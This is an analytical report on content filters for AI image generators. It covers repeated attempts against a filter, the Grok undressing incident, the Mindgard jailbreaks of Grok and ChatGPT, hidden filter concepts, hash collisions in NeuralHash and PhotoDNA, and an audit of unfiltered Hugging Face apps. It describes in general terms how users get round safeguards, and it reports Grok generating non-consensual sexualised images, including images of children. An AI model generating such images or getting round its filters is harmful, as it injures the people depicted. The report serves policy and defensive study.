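If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, the user has an even chance of succeeding at least once within 69 attempts, which a patient person could make in an evening. The chance rises to about 63% after 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100) and over 99% after 500.

Now suppose the provider closes an account at its fifth block. The user gets nothing through only if the filter blocks all of the first five attempts, so the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. The filter is as accurate as before, but the user has far fewer chances to get an image past it.

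The ban works less well with a worse filter. The table adds a much better filter and two miss rates from published tests: about 4% for Ant Group's SingGuard-8B and about 14% for Hugging Face's newer prompt filter at a threshold of 0.50.

| Miss rate per attempt | Account closed at fifth block | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 4% | 18% | 98% | Almost 100% |
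| 14% | 54% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If the filter misses 14% of prohibited pictures, more than half of abusive users would get at least one through before losing their accounts. A ban limits how much an abusive user can do with one account, but it can't make up for a poor filter.

Strict bans also affect innocent people. Hugging Face's newer filter blocked about 1% of harmless prompts at the same threshold. If those errors are independent, a customer who sends 500 harmless requests has a 56% chance of reaching five blocks. A provider that closed accounts automatically would soon lose some of its most active customers. To avoid this, it could let old blocks expire or have a person review the account first. Black Forest Labs reserves bans for people who "intentionally and repeatedly" violate its policies, and a count of refusals is not enough to establish intent.

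### Where the arithmetic is too simple

Real attempts aren't independent, and the errors this causes go in both directions.

If a filter always gives the same prompt the same score, a prompt it refuses once will be refused every time. A 1% miss rate could also mean that the filter misses every request of one kind, which makes up 1% of prohibited requests, and catches all the rest. Most users would then fail however often they tried, and a few would succeed the first time. The formula fits filters that check finished pictures better, because a generator normally starts from new random values, so the same prompt produces a different picture with a different score each time.

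Users learn from both refusals and the pictures that get through. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1% and doubles with every attempt, reaching 16% on the fifth. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is then 28%, compared with 5% if each attempt had a 1% chance. The doubling is invented, but any learning at all makes the 5% figure too low.

People can also replace banned accounts. Each new account allows five more attempts, so someone with 14 accounts gets 70, which raises the chance of success back to about half when the miss rate is 1%. How well a ban works therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account. This is easy on a free service that asks only for an email address. Requiring a payment card makes it slower and leaves a better trail for investigators.

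Users can also pool what they learn. If a thousand people make one attempt each, someone will almost certainly succeed, and that person may tell the others. No limit on individual accounts prevents this. The provider can still limit how long the gap stays open, so its speed matters as much as its filter's miss rate:

harm from a gap ≈ prohibited pictures per day × days until the patch

On a local copy, the number of days has no upper limit.

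### When the attacker has the same filter

The 5% figure also depends on people having to probe the filter through the service, where the provider can count their attempts. Someone with a copy of the filter can test requests at home as often as they like, without appearing in anyone's logs, and then send the service only the ones that passed.

Suppose half of the requests that pass the filter at home also pass on the service, and that attempts are again independent. The chance of at least one success before the fifth block is then 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%. If only one in ten passes on the service, the chance is 41%, compared with 5% for a user without a copy of the filter. If the service relies entirely on the same public filter, nearly everything that passes at home will pass there too, so a limit of five attempts offers almost no protection. The obvious response is to keep the filter secret, though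 how much that helps is a separate question.

A person who can download the filter can usually download a generator too, but may still have reasons to use the filter to get past a hosted service's checks. Filters are often much smaller than generators. Hugging Face's first NCII prompt filter is less than a hundredth the size of FLUX.2 [dev], so a computer far too weak for the generator could run the filter easily. A hosted service may also offer something that no local copy does, such as a model available only in hosted form, like FLUX 3.1 Image, or the audience of a social network.

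### Layers on a paid service

A provider can make a copied filter less useful to an attacker by adding other filters that the attacker doesn't have. One example is Black Forest Labs' paid API, which lets other companies' software use its hosted models.

For FLUX.2 [pro], one of these hosted models, Black Forest Labs uses its own filters and others from Microsoft and Hive, a content moderation company. Together, they check prompts, uploads and finished pictures for sexual content, hate, violence and gore, and depictions of self-harm. The service also attaches cryptographically signed metadata to each picture, recording that the company's model produced it. The metadata doesn't block anything, but it can help a website identify the picture later. The company also has a reporting relationship with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects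 reports of CSAM.

The filters that come with FLUX.2 [dev] cover only sexual content and intellectual property, and the model card lists Hive's and Microsoft's filters only for the hosted service. Even a user who leaves every included filter on therefore has narrower protection than a paying customer of the hosted service. The download also includes example watermarking code, which the user can adopt or ignore.

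Several filters can do much better than one. If a prompt filter and an output filter each miss 10% of abusive requests, only 1% get past both, provided their errors are unrelated. If they miss the same requests, 10% still get through. Real filters fall between these cases. Prompt filters and output filters inspect different things, which should make their errors somewhat less correlated, and using filters from several suppliers may help for the same reason. But more filters of the same kind still can't detect consent.

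False positives also add up. Three filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests would together block almost 3% if their errors were unrelated.

Black Forest Labs reports that industry-standard moderation can nearly eliminate the vulnerabilities left in its models after safety training, and cites follow-up tests with Cinder, the outside firm that tested FLUX.2. It gives no miss rate for those tests, so the formula for repeated attempts can't be applied to them. The claim is plausible for a service that keeps its filters running and watches its accounts, but it doesn't apply to someone who has removed the filters.

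### Grok in January 2026

A provider can have all these powers and still not use them. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which at the time also owned the social network X. X users could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly.

On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users had asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. Three groups estimated how much of the output was sexual.

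AI Forensics published the first estimate on 5 January in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), while Grok was still generating the images in large numbers. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, published their estimates later that month.

| Who made the estimate | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
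| The New York Times | 525,000, sorted by AI models with some manual checks | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000 | About 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children |

The definitions differ. The Center counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised, and none of the three could tell how many of the people had consented. But even the lowest estimate is 1.8 million pictures. The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated more than 23,000 in total. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats this estimate as a minimum ("at least 23,000"), but sampling error alone would allow for anything between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

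Grok's users mostly got sexually explicit images by asking for them, rather than by probing the filter. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, describes a "Spicy Mode" that produced such images from simple prompts. Limiting the number of attempts makes no difference if a service fulfils the request the first time. xAI could switch Grok's safeguards on or off, but users could not.

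Grok also did harm on a scale that would be hard to reach with local copies. Users needed no download, graphics card or technical skill, and each picture went straight to a public audience. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues. A badly run hosted service can therefore be more dangerous than an open-weight model, at least in the short term.

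Once X acted, though, its decisions applied to everyone who used the Grok account. On 8 January it limited image generation there to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it announced that it had blocked the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also blocked users from generating such pictures where they are illegal. No developer could impose any of these limits on a model people had already downloaded.

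By Lawfare's count, two full weeks passed between the start of the controversy and the new guardrails. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts the Center's estimate into 190 sexualised images a minute, or more than a quarter of a million a day. At that rate, acting two days earlier might have prevented half a million of them.

The restrictions covered Grok's account on X, but in late January Conger and colleagues reported that people could still generate sexual content in private through Grok's own app and website. Researchers could count the pictures on X because Grok posted them publicly, but only the company could count the private ones. No company has a count of the pictures people make with local copies.

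Governments had options they lack with downloaded files. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. California's attorney general opened an investigation. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened one on 12 January. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it has used its formal powers to obtain extensive information from the company. Ofcom can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to have internet providers block the site.

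These powers have worked slowly. By its update of 14 October, nine months later, Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content but still hadn't decided whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people in them hadn't consented. Asking users about consent would not have helped there, because they had already said there was none. The EU has since banned tools that make such images, from 1 December (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed more AI rules or only had to enforce the ones it had.

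### Hosted safeguards under attack

Hosted services also let through some images that their providers are trying to block. By July 2026, researchers at Mindgard, an AI security company, had evaded the image safeguards of ChatGPT and Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

When Axios tried to reproduce the result, Grok refused repeatedly. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true, because a short run of refusals is weak evidence that a safeguard works. If one attempt in ten succeeded, a journalist who made ten independent attempts would still see only refusals 35% of the time. A company that wants to know whether its miss rate is below 1% needs hundreds of attempts, and its testers should learn from the results, as real attackers do.

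Because OpenAI hosts ChatGPT, each fix to its filter applies to every user as soon as OpenAI installs it, though fixing one flaw at a time may never close every gap. According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier flaw that let users create nude deepfakes of real people. The researchers then showed the BBC a new image they had made another way, and OpenAI continued to add protections. By contrast, an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion from August 2022 still checks for the same 17 concepts, if its owner has left the checker on.

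## Does it help to keep the filter's workings secret?

An attacker with a copy of a filter can practise evading it in private, so a provider has a reason not to share it. Stable Diffusion's developers couldn't withhold their checker because it had to run on other people's computers, so they published it but kept one part secret.

### Seventeen concepts without their names

Anyone could read the checker's code and the threshold for each of its 17 concepts, but not the concepts' names, because the concepts were released only as embeddings.

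The people involved gave two different reasons for hiding the filter's concepts. When Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and the researchers who had brought the model to Hugging Face, they were told that the aim was to limit users' exposure to explicit content. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the contributor natolambert wrote for the model's Hugging Face page that the concepts were "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter."

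Both reasons may be true, but they call for different measures. A developer can spare readers some crude words by putting the list in a separate file behind a warning, but has to keep the list from everyone to stop people from working out the filter.

Keeping the list of concepts secret didn't work. Within two months of the public release, Rando and colleagues had recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and come very close on the other two. They then learned that the plain list was already in a public repository belonging to LAION, the group that assembled Stable Diffusion's training images. Nothing linked to the list. The repository's front page, LAION's *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022), describes a different filter for sexual images and mentions neither the list nor Stable Diffusion.

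Rando and colleagues couldn't explain why the LAION list has five special-care concepts and the released checker only three. The Stable Diffusion developers hadn't pointed to the repository even when someone asked them directly what the concepts were. The researchers attribute the confusion to the field being new and fragmented.

### What the secrecy cost

In the discussion under natolambert's change, a user asked for at least "broad hints" of what the checker detected besides nudity. The user explained that people might want to be sure it blocked certain things, or to know whether it blocked too much for their purposes. Someone passed the question to two colleagues, and the thread ends there. In fact, the checker detected only nudity and other sexual content.

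That answer would have mattered to a developer building, say, a story-illustration app for children in September 2022. Given a program called a safety checker with 17 unnamed concepts, the developer could reasonably have assumed that at least one of them covered gore. Testing a few pictures would have shown that none did, and careful developers presumably ran such tests. But Rando and colleagues argue that the lack of documentation kept app developers from assessing the risks properly and adding stronger filters where they needed them. One sentence on the model's page would have been enough to tell developers what the filter covered, without using any crude words.

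Keeping the list secret can also make an accidental result look deliberate. A user who saw the checker black out harmless pictures of Donald Trump but not of Joe Biden might well have suspected that someone had put a politician on the list. Anyone who has the list can see that it contains no politicians.

The suspicion could also be correct. A developer under pressure from a government could add a dissident's name as an eighteenth embedding, and users would get the same black square and warning about sexual content. Rando and colleagues raise censorship as a risk of hidden lists in general. They found no sign of it in Stable Diffusion, but they had to recover the list to check.

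These drawbacks most affected the people who would have read the documentation, and the secrecy gave very little protection in return. Recovering the list took about a minute of computing on a graphics card that anyone could rent for less than a dollar, though the researchers' time cost more. An attacker practising on a downloaded copy didn't need the list.

### Kerckhoffs's principle, and where it stops

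The researchers' objection rests on Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography. In its modern form, the rule is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Auguste Kerckhoffs published the original version in 1883 as one of six requirements for military ciphers. He wrote that the system should not depend on secrecy, and that it should be no problem if the enemy got hold of it.

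An army that issues a thousand cipher machines will eventually lose one. If its security depends on the key, it can change the key that night, whereas if it depends on the machine's design, the army has to replace all thousand. An open design also lets friendly experts look for mistakes before an enemy finds them.

By this standard, the hidden concept list was a bad secret. The developers sent it to everyone who downloaded the model and couldn't take it back after it leaked. It was also easier to guess than a good key, which is a long random number that any other random number could replace. A filter for sexual images has to look for sexual concepts, so outsiders already know roughly what is on its list.

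Publishing a checker's workings does not make it secure, though. Encryption can withstand an enemy who has the machine and the coded message because the enemy lacks the key. The person a local checker is supposed to stop has the code, the stored concepts, the thresholds and the picture, and can also run the generator without the checker. There is no key left to protect, and encrypting the stored concepts wouldn't create one, because the computer would have to decrypt them to use them and the user controls the computer.

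Publishing the design of a local checker lets outsiders find gaps and odd false positives, though it does not make the checker secure. Fixing these problems helps the people who want a filter and the websites that run one.

### What a server can keep secret

In a hosted service, the filter's parameters and thresholds are something like a secret key. The provider holds them, and users see only whether a request went through.

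Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) argues for secrecy in a related field. Perceptual hashing turns an image into a short fingerprint, called a hash, so that nearly identical images get nearly identical hashes. A platform can then compare each upload's hash with a database of hashes of known illegal images. Unlike a safety checker, this method finds only copies of known images and can't judge a newly generated one, but the question of what to keep secret is much the same.

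Ofcom notes that many of the attacks researchers had demonstrated required a copy of the hash function or knowledge of at least one database entry. A platform that restricts access to both can prevent those attacks. It can also often detect and respond to attacks on a function that runs on its own servers, which is considerably harder when the function runs on users' devices.

Even on a server, secrets can leak out gradually. Ofcom warns that someone who can choose the inputs and observe the results may still be able to infer some of the settings. It adds that these systems resist attack best when every component is secret, but that public scrutiny could reduce their errors and make people more willing to accept them.

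Providers can avoid part of this problem because customers and attackers need different information. A customer needs to know, for example, that a filter covers nudity but not gore, and roughly how often it is wrong. An attacker gains little from the list of categories, since a handful of requests would reveal it anyway. The exact thresholds are more useful to an attacker, and most customers can do without them. Thresholds are also easy to change if they leak, so by Kerckhoffs's reasoning they make a better secret than the parameters of a large filter, which would take a new training run to replace.

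### NeuralHash: open code and a secret on the server

Apple and Microsoft made opposite choices about secrecy for their perceptual hash functions.

Apple (2021) described a plan to find known CSAM among photos that people uploaded to iCloud Photos. A hash function called NeuralHash would run on the user's phone, in code that security researchers could inspect. The phone would also hold an encrypted database of hashes, but it couldn't determine whether a photo had matched. Apple's servers could read the results only after an account passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. A second, independent hash function on the servers would then check those matches, and human reviewers would look at the ones it confirmed.

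Apple's system comes close to what Kerckhoffs asked for, with open code on the phone and the key on Apple's servers. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against*, said Apple had designed the system "so the hash function doesn't need to remain secret."

Apple also had an answer to the worry about censorship. Nobody can publish a database of CSAM for inspection, so Apple planned to include only hashes that at least two child safety organisations, working under different governments, had submitted independently. No single government could then have added a political image. A safety checker's developer with a good reason to hide a list could similarly have independent bodies vouch for it.

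*Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier, 2021) reported in August 2021 that NeuralHash was already in iOS 14.3, a version of the iPhone's operating system. Within hours of the code appearing online, researchers had produced two completely different images with the same hash. Apple replied that the code was a generic version, not the final one, and that it had never meant the algorithm to be secret.

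Schneier, a security expert, thought Apple had never seriously considered how people would attack the system as a whole. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* gave a calmer assessment, arguing that keeping NeuralHash secret would have made evasion harder but undercut Apple's promise that outsiders could verify the software. Apple had already designed the system on the assumption that nobody would try very hard to evade it, since it covered only photos that people chose to upload to iCloud.

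Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, reports that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose Apple hasn't disclosed. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found unaltered photographs of different people's faces that had the same hash, and found that the function often failed to match images it should have. Apple reproduced all of their results and told them it was investigating solutions.

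The developer of an open-weight generator can't copy Apple's arrangement. Apple could keep part of the process secret because the photos had to pass through its servers, but a picture made on a local copy doesn't have to pass through any server. The developer could have the software send every picture to a server for approval before showing it, but then the generator would no longer work offline, the server would receive information about every picture, and the user could still remove this step.

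### PhotoDNA: seventeen years of restricted access

Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009, also to find known CSAM. Microsoft provides it free, but only to law enforcement and qualifying organisations, and has never published the algorithm. Researchers later obtained working copies through leaks, which produced the right hash for any image without revealing the mathematics behind it.

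In March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs matched PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images (*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*). They concluded that PhotoDNA is unreliable for detecting illicit content. They could also recover the rough shapes of a picture from its hash, although Microsoft describes the hash as "not reversible."

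PhotoDNA's design stayed at least partly secret for seventeen years, and the restrictions may well have stopped some people from evading it, though nobody can count how many. But the restrictions also made it hard to check its supporters' claims. In 2023 the European Commission put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced that figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA. They know of no rigorous independent test that confirms the figure, and the report doesn't explain how Farid arrived at it.

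The exact false-alarm rate matters a great deal at this scale. Suppose online services check 5 billion harmless pictures a day. They would get one false alarm every ten days at a rate of 1 in 50 billion, but 5,000 a day at 1 in a million, the cautious rate Apple assumed when planning for NeuralHash's errors. A government deciding whether to require such checks would want to know which rate is closer to the truth, and outsiders can't test that without access to the function.

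PhotoDNA is also the kind of secret Kerckhoffs warned about, because more than 150 organisations use it and it is hard to replace. Ofcom points out that nobody knows how to convert a database of hashes from one function to another. To switch functions, the organisations that maintain these databases would probably have to rehash the original images, which are often illegal to keep. Meta released PDQ, its own function for the same purpose, under an open-source licence in 2019.

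Experts still disagree about how reliable the detection technology is. In *Separating fact from fiction on the technology*, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which maintains a list of hashes of known CSAM, rejects the idea that these tools are immature or unreliable and argues that PhotoDNA can recognise images even after someone has modified them to avoid detection. By 1 December 2026, 594 researchers had signed an open letter that calls detection by perceptual hashing "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed," according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). The disagreement is partly about how the tools are used. The letter opposes scanning everyone's private messages, and a tool that is good at finding known images that keep circulating can still make too many mistakes for that purpose.

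### Proposals from 2022, and what became of them

Rando and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop on machine learning safety in 2022 and borrowed most of their proposals from computer security. They recommended that developers document their safeguards openly and maintain a public list of known failures, as the software industry does for vulnerabilities. Teams behind popular models, they added, should have a security policy and a dedicated contact for anyone who finds a flaw, and should release new models in stages. They directed this advice at hosted services too, and criticised OpenAI for describing DALL-E's filter only in general terms.

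A public list of the filter's failures informs attackers as well as deployers. This matters most to websites that rely on the filter, because they are exposed from the day the list is published until they install a fix.

Security researchers usually tell the developer about a flaw privately before publishing it, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel did with Apple and Microsoft. That is harder with a downloadable filter, because its developer doesn't know everyone who deploys it and can't warn them all quietly. A reasonable compromise is to publish the general weakness at once, for example that the filter doesn't check for violence or works badly in languages other than English, and to hold back the specific examples that get past it.

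The original checker's documentation falls well short of the advice. The checker had no model card in September 2022. It now has one, the *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* from CompVis, the LMU Munich group that shared the checker. In June 2025, the card's entries for the developer, training data, test results and contact all still read "More information needed."

Some newer releases do better. Hugging Face published the error counts and known weaknesses of its second NCII filter. The model card for FLUX.2 [dev] names the two categories its filters cover, so an app developer can see that violence isn't one of them. Black Forest Labs also commissioned outside testing before release, which provides some of the benefits of a staged release.

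Filters such as ShieldGemma 2 and LlavaGuard have no hidden list to recover, because the deployer can read and change the policy. But the policy describes only what the filter is supposed to block. Its actual behavior depends on millions or billions of parameters that nobody can read like a list of 17 words, so a deployer has to rely on test results to know what it blocks.

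## Who runs the checkers in practice, and what happens without them?

A filter's accuracy and documentation matter only if somebody runs it. Nobody can count the filters on private computers, but the code of public demo apps is visible. In June 2026, AI Forensics used a language model to read the code of hundreds of these apps on Hugging Face.

### Nearly 500 demo apps

Besides storing models for download, Hugging Face hosts small web apps called Spaces, where visitors can try a model in a browser. It hosted about 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026. A Space's creator writes the code, and Hugging Face runs it.

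On 25 June, AI Forensics collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks. It then used the language model GLM-5.2 to search the source code of every Space that produced images or video for checks on inputs or outputs. Senator Margaret Hassan, writing to Hugging Face for the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), put the number of Spaces reviewed at nearly 500.

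Only about 15 of them (3%) showed evidence of a filter for finished images or video. None checked prompts or uploaded pictures. Those with a filter typically used the 2022 Stable Diffusion checker. Developers can download newer filters such as ShieldGemma 2, so a lack of tools doesn't explain the result.

The true share may be somewhat higher. AI Forensics looked only for moderation in each app's own code, so it could have missed apps that rely on the checker Stable Diffusion's software runs by default, or that send prompts to an outside company that filters them on its own servers. It also warns that GLM-5.2, the language model that classified the apps, may have misclassified some. But even if the model missed two filtered apps for every one it found, the share would be only 9%.

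The most-liked Spaces aren't a random sample, and AI Forensics left out private ones. Some apps have little need for a filter because their models can't make prohibited pictures, so AI Forensics tested what the models could do.

### One plain request

The researchers gave the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and the same six-word request to undress her. Seven of the nine complied, even though the researchers used no tricks to get around a safeguard.

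Nine models is a small sample, but they were among the first that a visitor looking for an image editor would find. The woman in the picture didn't exist, so the test harmed nobody. The models presumably treat a photograph of a real woman the same way, since the picture doesn't show whether she exists.

Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026) contrasts this with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which have measures against such requests. Mindgard showed that people can get past ChatGPT's safeguards with effort, whereas abusive users of these Spaces needed no skill or patience.

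The test can't show why two models didn't comply. They may have had safeguards in their weights, or they may have been worse at this kind of edit. For the other seven, an app that ran even the old Stable Diffusion checker would probably have blocked at least some of the results, because that checker has a stored concept for bare breasts.

### A week of real requests

AI Forensics also wanted to know how people use such apps, but no dataset of real requests existed, so it put up its own image-editing Spaces. These looked like ordinary editors and weren't advertised for sexual content. They logged what users submitted and always returned an error message instead of a picture.

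In one week the Spaces collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. To spare the researchers, Google's Gemma 4, a vision-language model, sorted the requests, and the team checked a subset by hand. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
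| Undressing or otherwise sexualising a woman | 95% of the 655 | 622 |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

The other 27% were everyday jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old picture.

Recognisable people appeared in fewer than one request in 25, even though scandals about fake nudes usually involve celebrities. A filter that blocked the names and faces of famous people would therefore have made little difference here.

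To protect users' privacy, AI Forensics didn't log accounts or internet addresses, so nobody knows how many people sent the 1,081 requests. Someone who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and each version would count separately. If people with sexual requests retried more often than people who wanted a background removed, that alone would raise the 73%. The requests came in 33 languages, so it's unlikely that a handful of people sent them all.

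AI Forensics calls the 73% a lower bound, since Spaces that advertise sexual content would presumably attract more of it. That seems right for those Spaces, but 73% is probably much too high for image editing as a whole. Apps without filters probably receive far more than their share of abusive requests, because someone whose request ChatGPT has refused has a reason to look for one, while someone who wants a background removed can use almost any editor.

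It is also unclear how many of the people in the uploaded pictures were real. Undressing an AI-generated adult doesn't create NCII, and some users may have uploaded photographs of themselves. The 655 requests are therefore an upper limit on this kind of attempted NCII in the sample.

Consent makes no difference for the 53 requests that targeted minors, but Gemma 4 may have misclassified some requests because it had to judge age from pictures and short texts. If it mistook 2% of the adults for minors, about 15 of the 53 would be errors. It could also have missed some children. In their later technical note, Bouchaud and Faddoul say that up to 4.5% of all requests targeted children, slightly below the 4.9% calculated from the original figures. Either figure means roughly 50 requests in a week to apps that nobody had promoted.

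### Who decided to leave the filter out

Spaces are hosted, so a visitor can't switch off a filter the author built in. The audit therefore measures what deployers choose to do, in the setting where a filter works best. Publishing a generator's weights let strangers build these apps, but they could still include the filter.

Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher, said that only developers can add safeguards to a Space and that most prefer not to, according to Europa Press. Developers have little incentive to add a filter. It takes them work to install, slows the app down for users and sometimes blocks harmless pictures, while the people it protects are mostly strangers who will never visit the app. Many developers probably also think of a Space as a demonstration of a model rather than a public service.

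The 3% figure can't be applied to private computers. A Space's author may have to add a filter, whereas Stable Diffusion installs with one already on. For that reason alone, a larger share of private copies than of Spaces could be running a filter. But a person who wants a prohibited picture has a much stronger motive to remove the filter than a developer has to omit it.

There is little direct evidence about private use. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, said in late 2025 that Australians had downloaded models from platforms like Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material. Some of it depicted real children, including survivors of sexual abuse. The regulator didn't say how many cases it knew of, or whether any of the models had come with a filter.

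### Hugging Face's answer

Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. After eSafety raised concerns, the company also changed its terms to require account holders to take steps to minimise the risk that others will use their models to make child sexual exploitation material. The new terms don't specifically require a filter, and by the following June hardly any of the popular Spaces had one.

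AI Forensics shared its findings with Hugging Face before publication. Hugging Face had not answered WIRED's questions when WIRED reported the findings on 28 July 2026. Some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after WIRED's inquiry, though WIRED couldn't tell whether the inquiry was the reason.

According to Hassan's letter of 30 July, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Bouchaud had told WIRED that the company could "easily" filter a system's inputs and outputs.

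They may be talking about different things. A Space can be almost any program, and its author decides how it receives a prompt and what it does with the picture, so a single filter may well be unable to handle all 1.5 million Spaces correctly. But only some Spaces are image editors, and Hugging Face could require a filter in those or build one into the templates that developers start from. It has published a prompt filter, NCII-Light-Guard, that is small enough for this use. AI Forensics wants the platform to go further and check prompts, uploads and finished pictures centrally, without waiting for each developer to act.

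On 5 August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests apps and identifies those that can produce NCII. Testing all 1.5 million Spaces by hand, at five minutes each, would take one person more than 60 years of full-time work. The prototype also works without anyone reading visitors' prompts. Its main weakness is that developers can change an app after it passes, so Hugging Face would have to keep repeating the test.

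Hassan, the senior Democrat on the committee, asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried to filter prompts or outputs and exactly what had prevented it. She also asked how many Spaces the company had identified as capable of producing NCII, how many it had removed, and how a victim could report one. She wanted to know how responsibility is divided between Hugging Face, the operator of a Space, the developer of the model and any outside provider. She set a deadline of 20 August, but no reply appears to be public as of early December.

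European authorities reacted just as quickly. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Childhood, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content online. The Commission said it was examining them, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026). Neither step seems to have led to a public decision yet.

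### Is a host responsible for what it hosts?

The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* sets out the case for leaving Hugging Face alone. The company doesn't build these tools or sell them for undressing people. If it were responsible for what users do with them, GitHub, where programmers share code, and every company that rents out servers would be responsible too. Defenders of open-source software who take this view think the safeguard belongs in the model and in the law.

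This argument is fairly persuasive for a stored file, which Hugging Face only distributes. It is weaker for a Space, because Hugging Face generates the image on its own computers and can shut the app down. A company that rents out servers is also better placed to act once someone tells it which apps are causing harm.

The same article misreads the audit when it claims that Hugging Face enforces its policy on only 3% of the tools. The 3% is the share of Spaces whose authors had written in a check on outputs. Hugging Face may have removed many abusive apps or very few, and Hassan asked for that number, among other things.

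Other reporting also casts doubt on how thorough enforcement is. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while plenty of similar ones remained. Those are a different kind of model, but the same content policy covers them. Stokel-Walker also notes that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has made the question more pressing. Nvidia now has its own open-weight image generator, so one company would both develop such models and own the main site that distributes them.

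### Models of particular people

Some files on these sites are generators fine-tuned to depict one person. Since the weights of Stable Diffusion and many FLUX models are public, anyone can train them further on pictures of a singer or a neighbour and share the result, often as a small add-on file.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 such variants that anyone could download from Hugging Face and Civitai, another site for sharing image models. Most were on Civitai, and 96% of all the variants targeted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making a variant took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

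People had downloaded these files almost 15 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times per variant on average. The researchers worked from metadata, such as file descriptions, so they could count the files offered and downloaded but not the pictures people made with them. Many of the descriptions signalled an intention to make NCII, though some people presumably wanted a fully clothed celebrity for a joke or fan art.

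Civitai later banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025. That is about one for every seven variants Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Banning models on one site evidently doesn't remove them from circulation, although it may make them harder to find. It is unknown how many of the people who used them on Civitai followed them to Hugging Face.

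Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models after journalists sent it links to them. A year later, Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, a research group, told WIRED that the site still hosted dozens of models that named real people.

A safety checker has almost no role in this trade, because people who download these models to make sexual pictures can leave it out. The hosting site is the last place where anyone else can intervene. It also has information that a filter lacks, because the file's title often includes the name of the person depicted.

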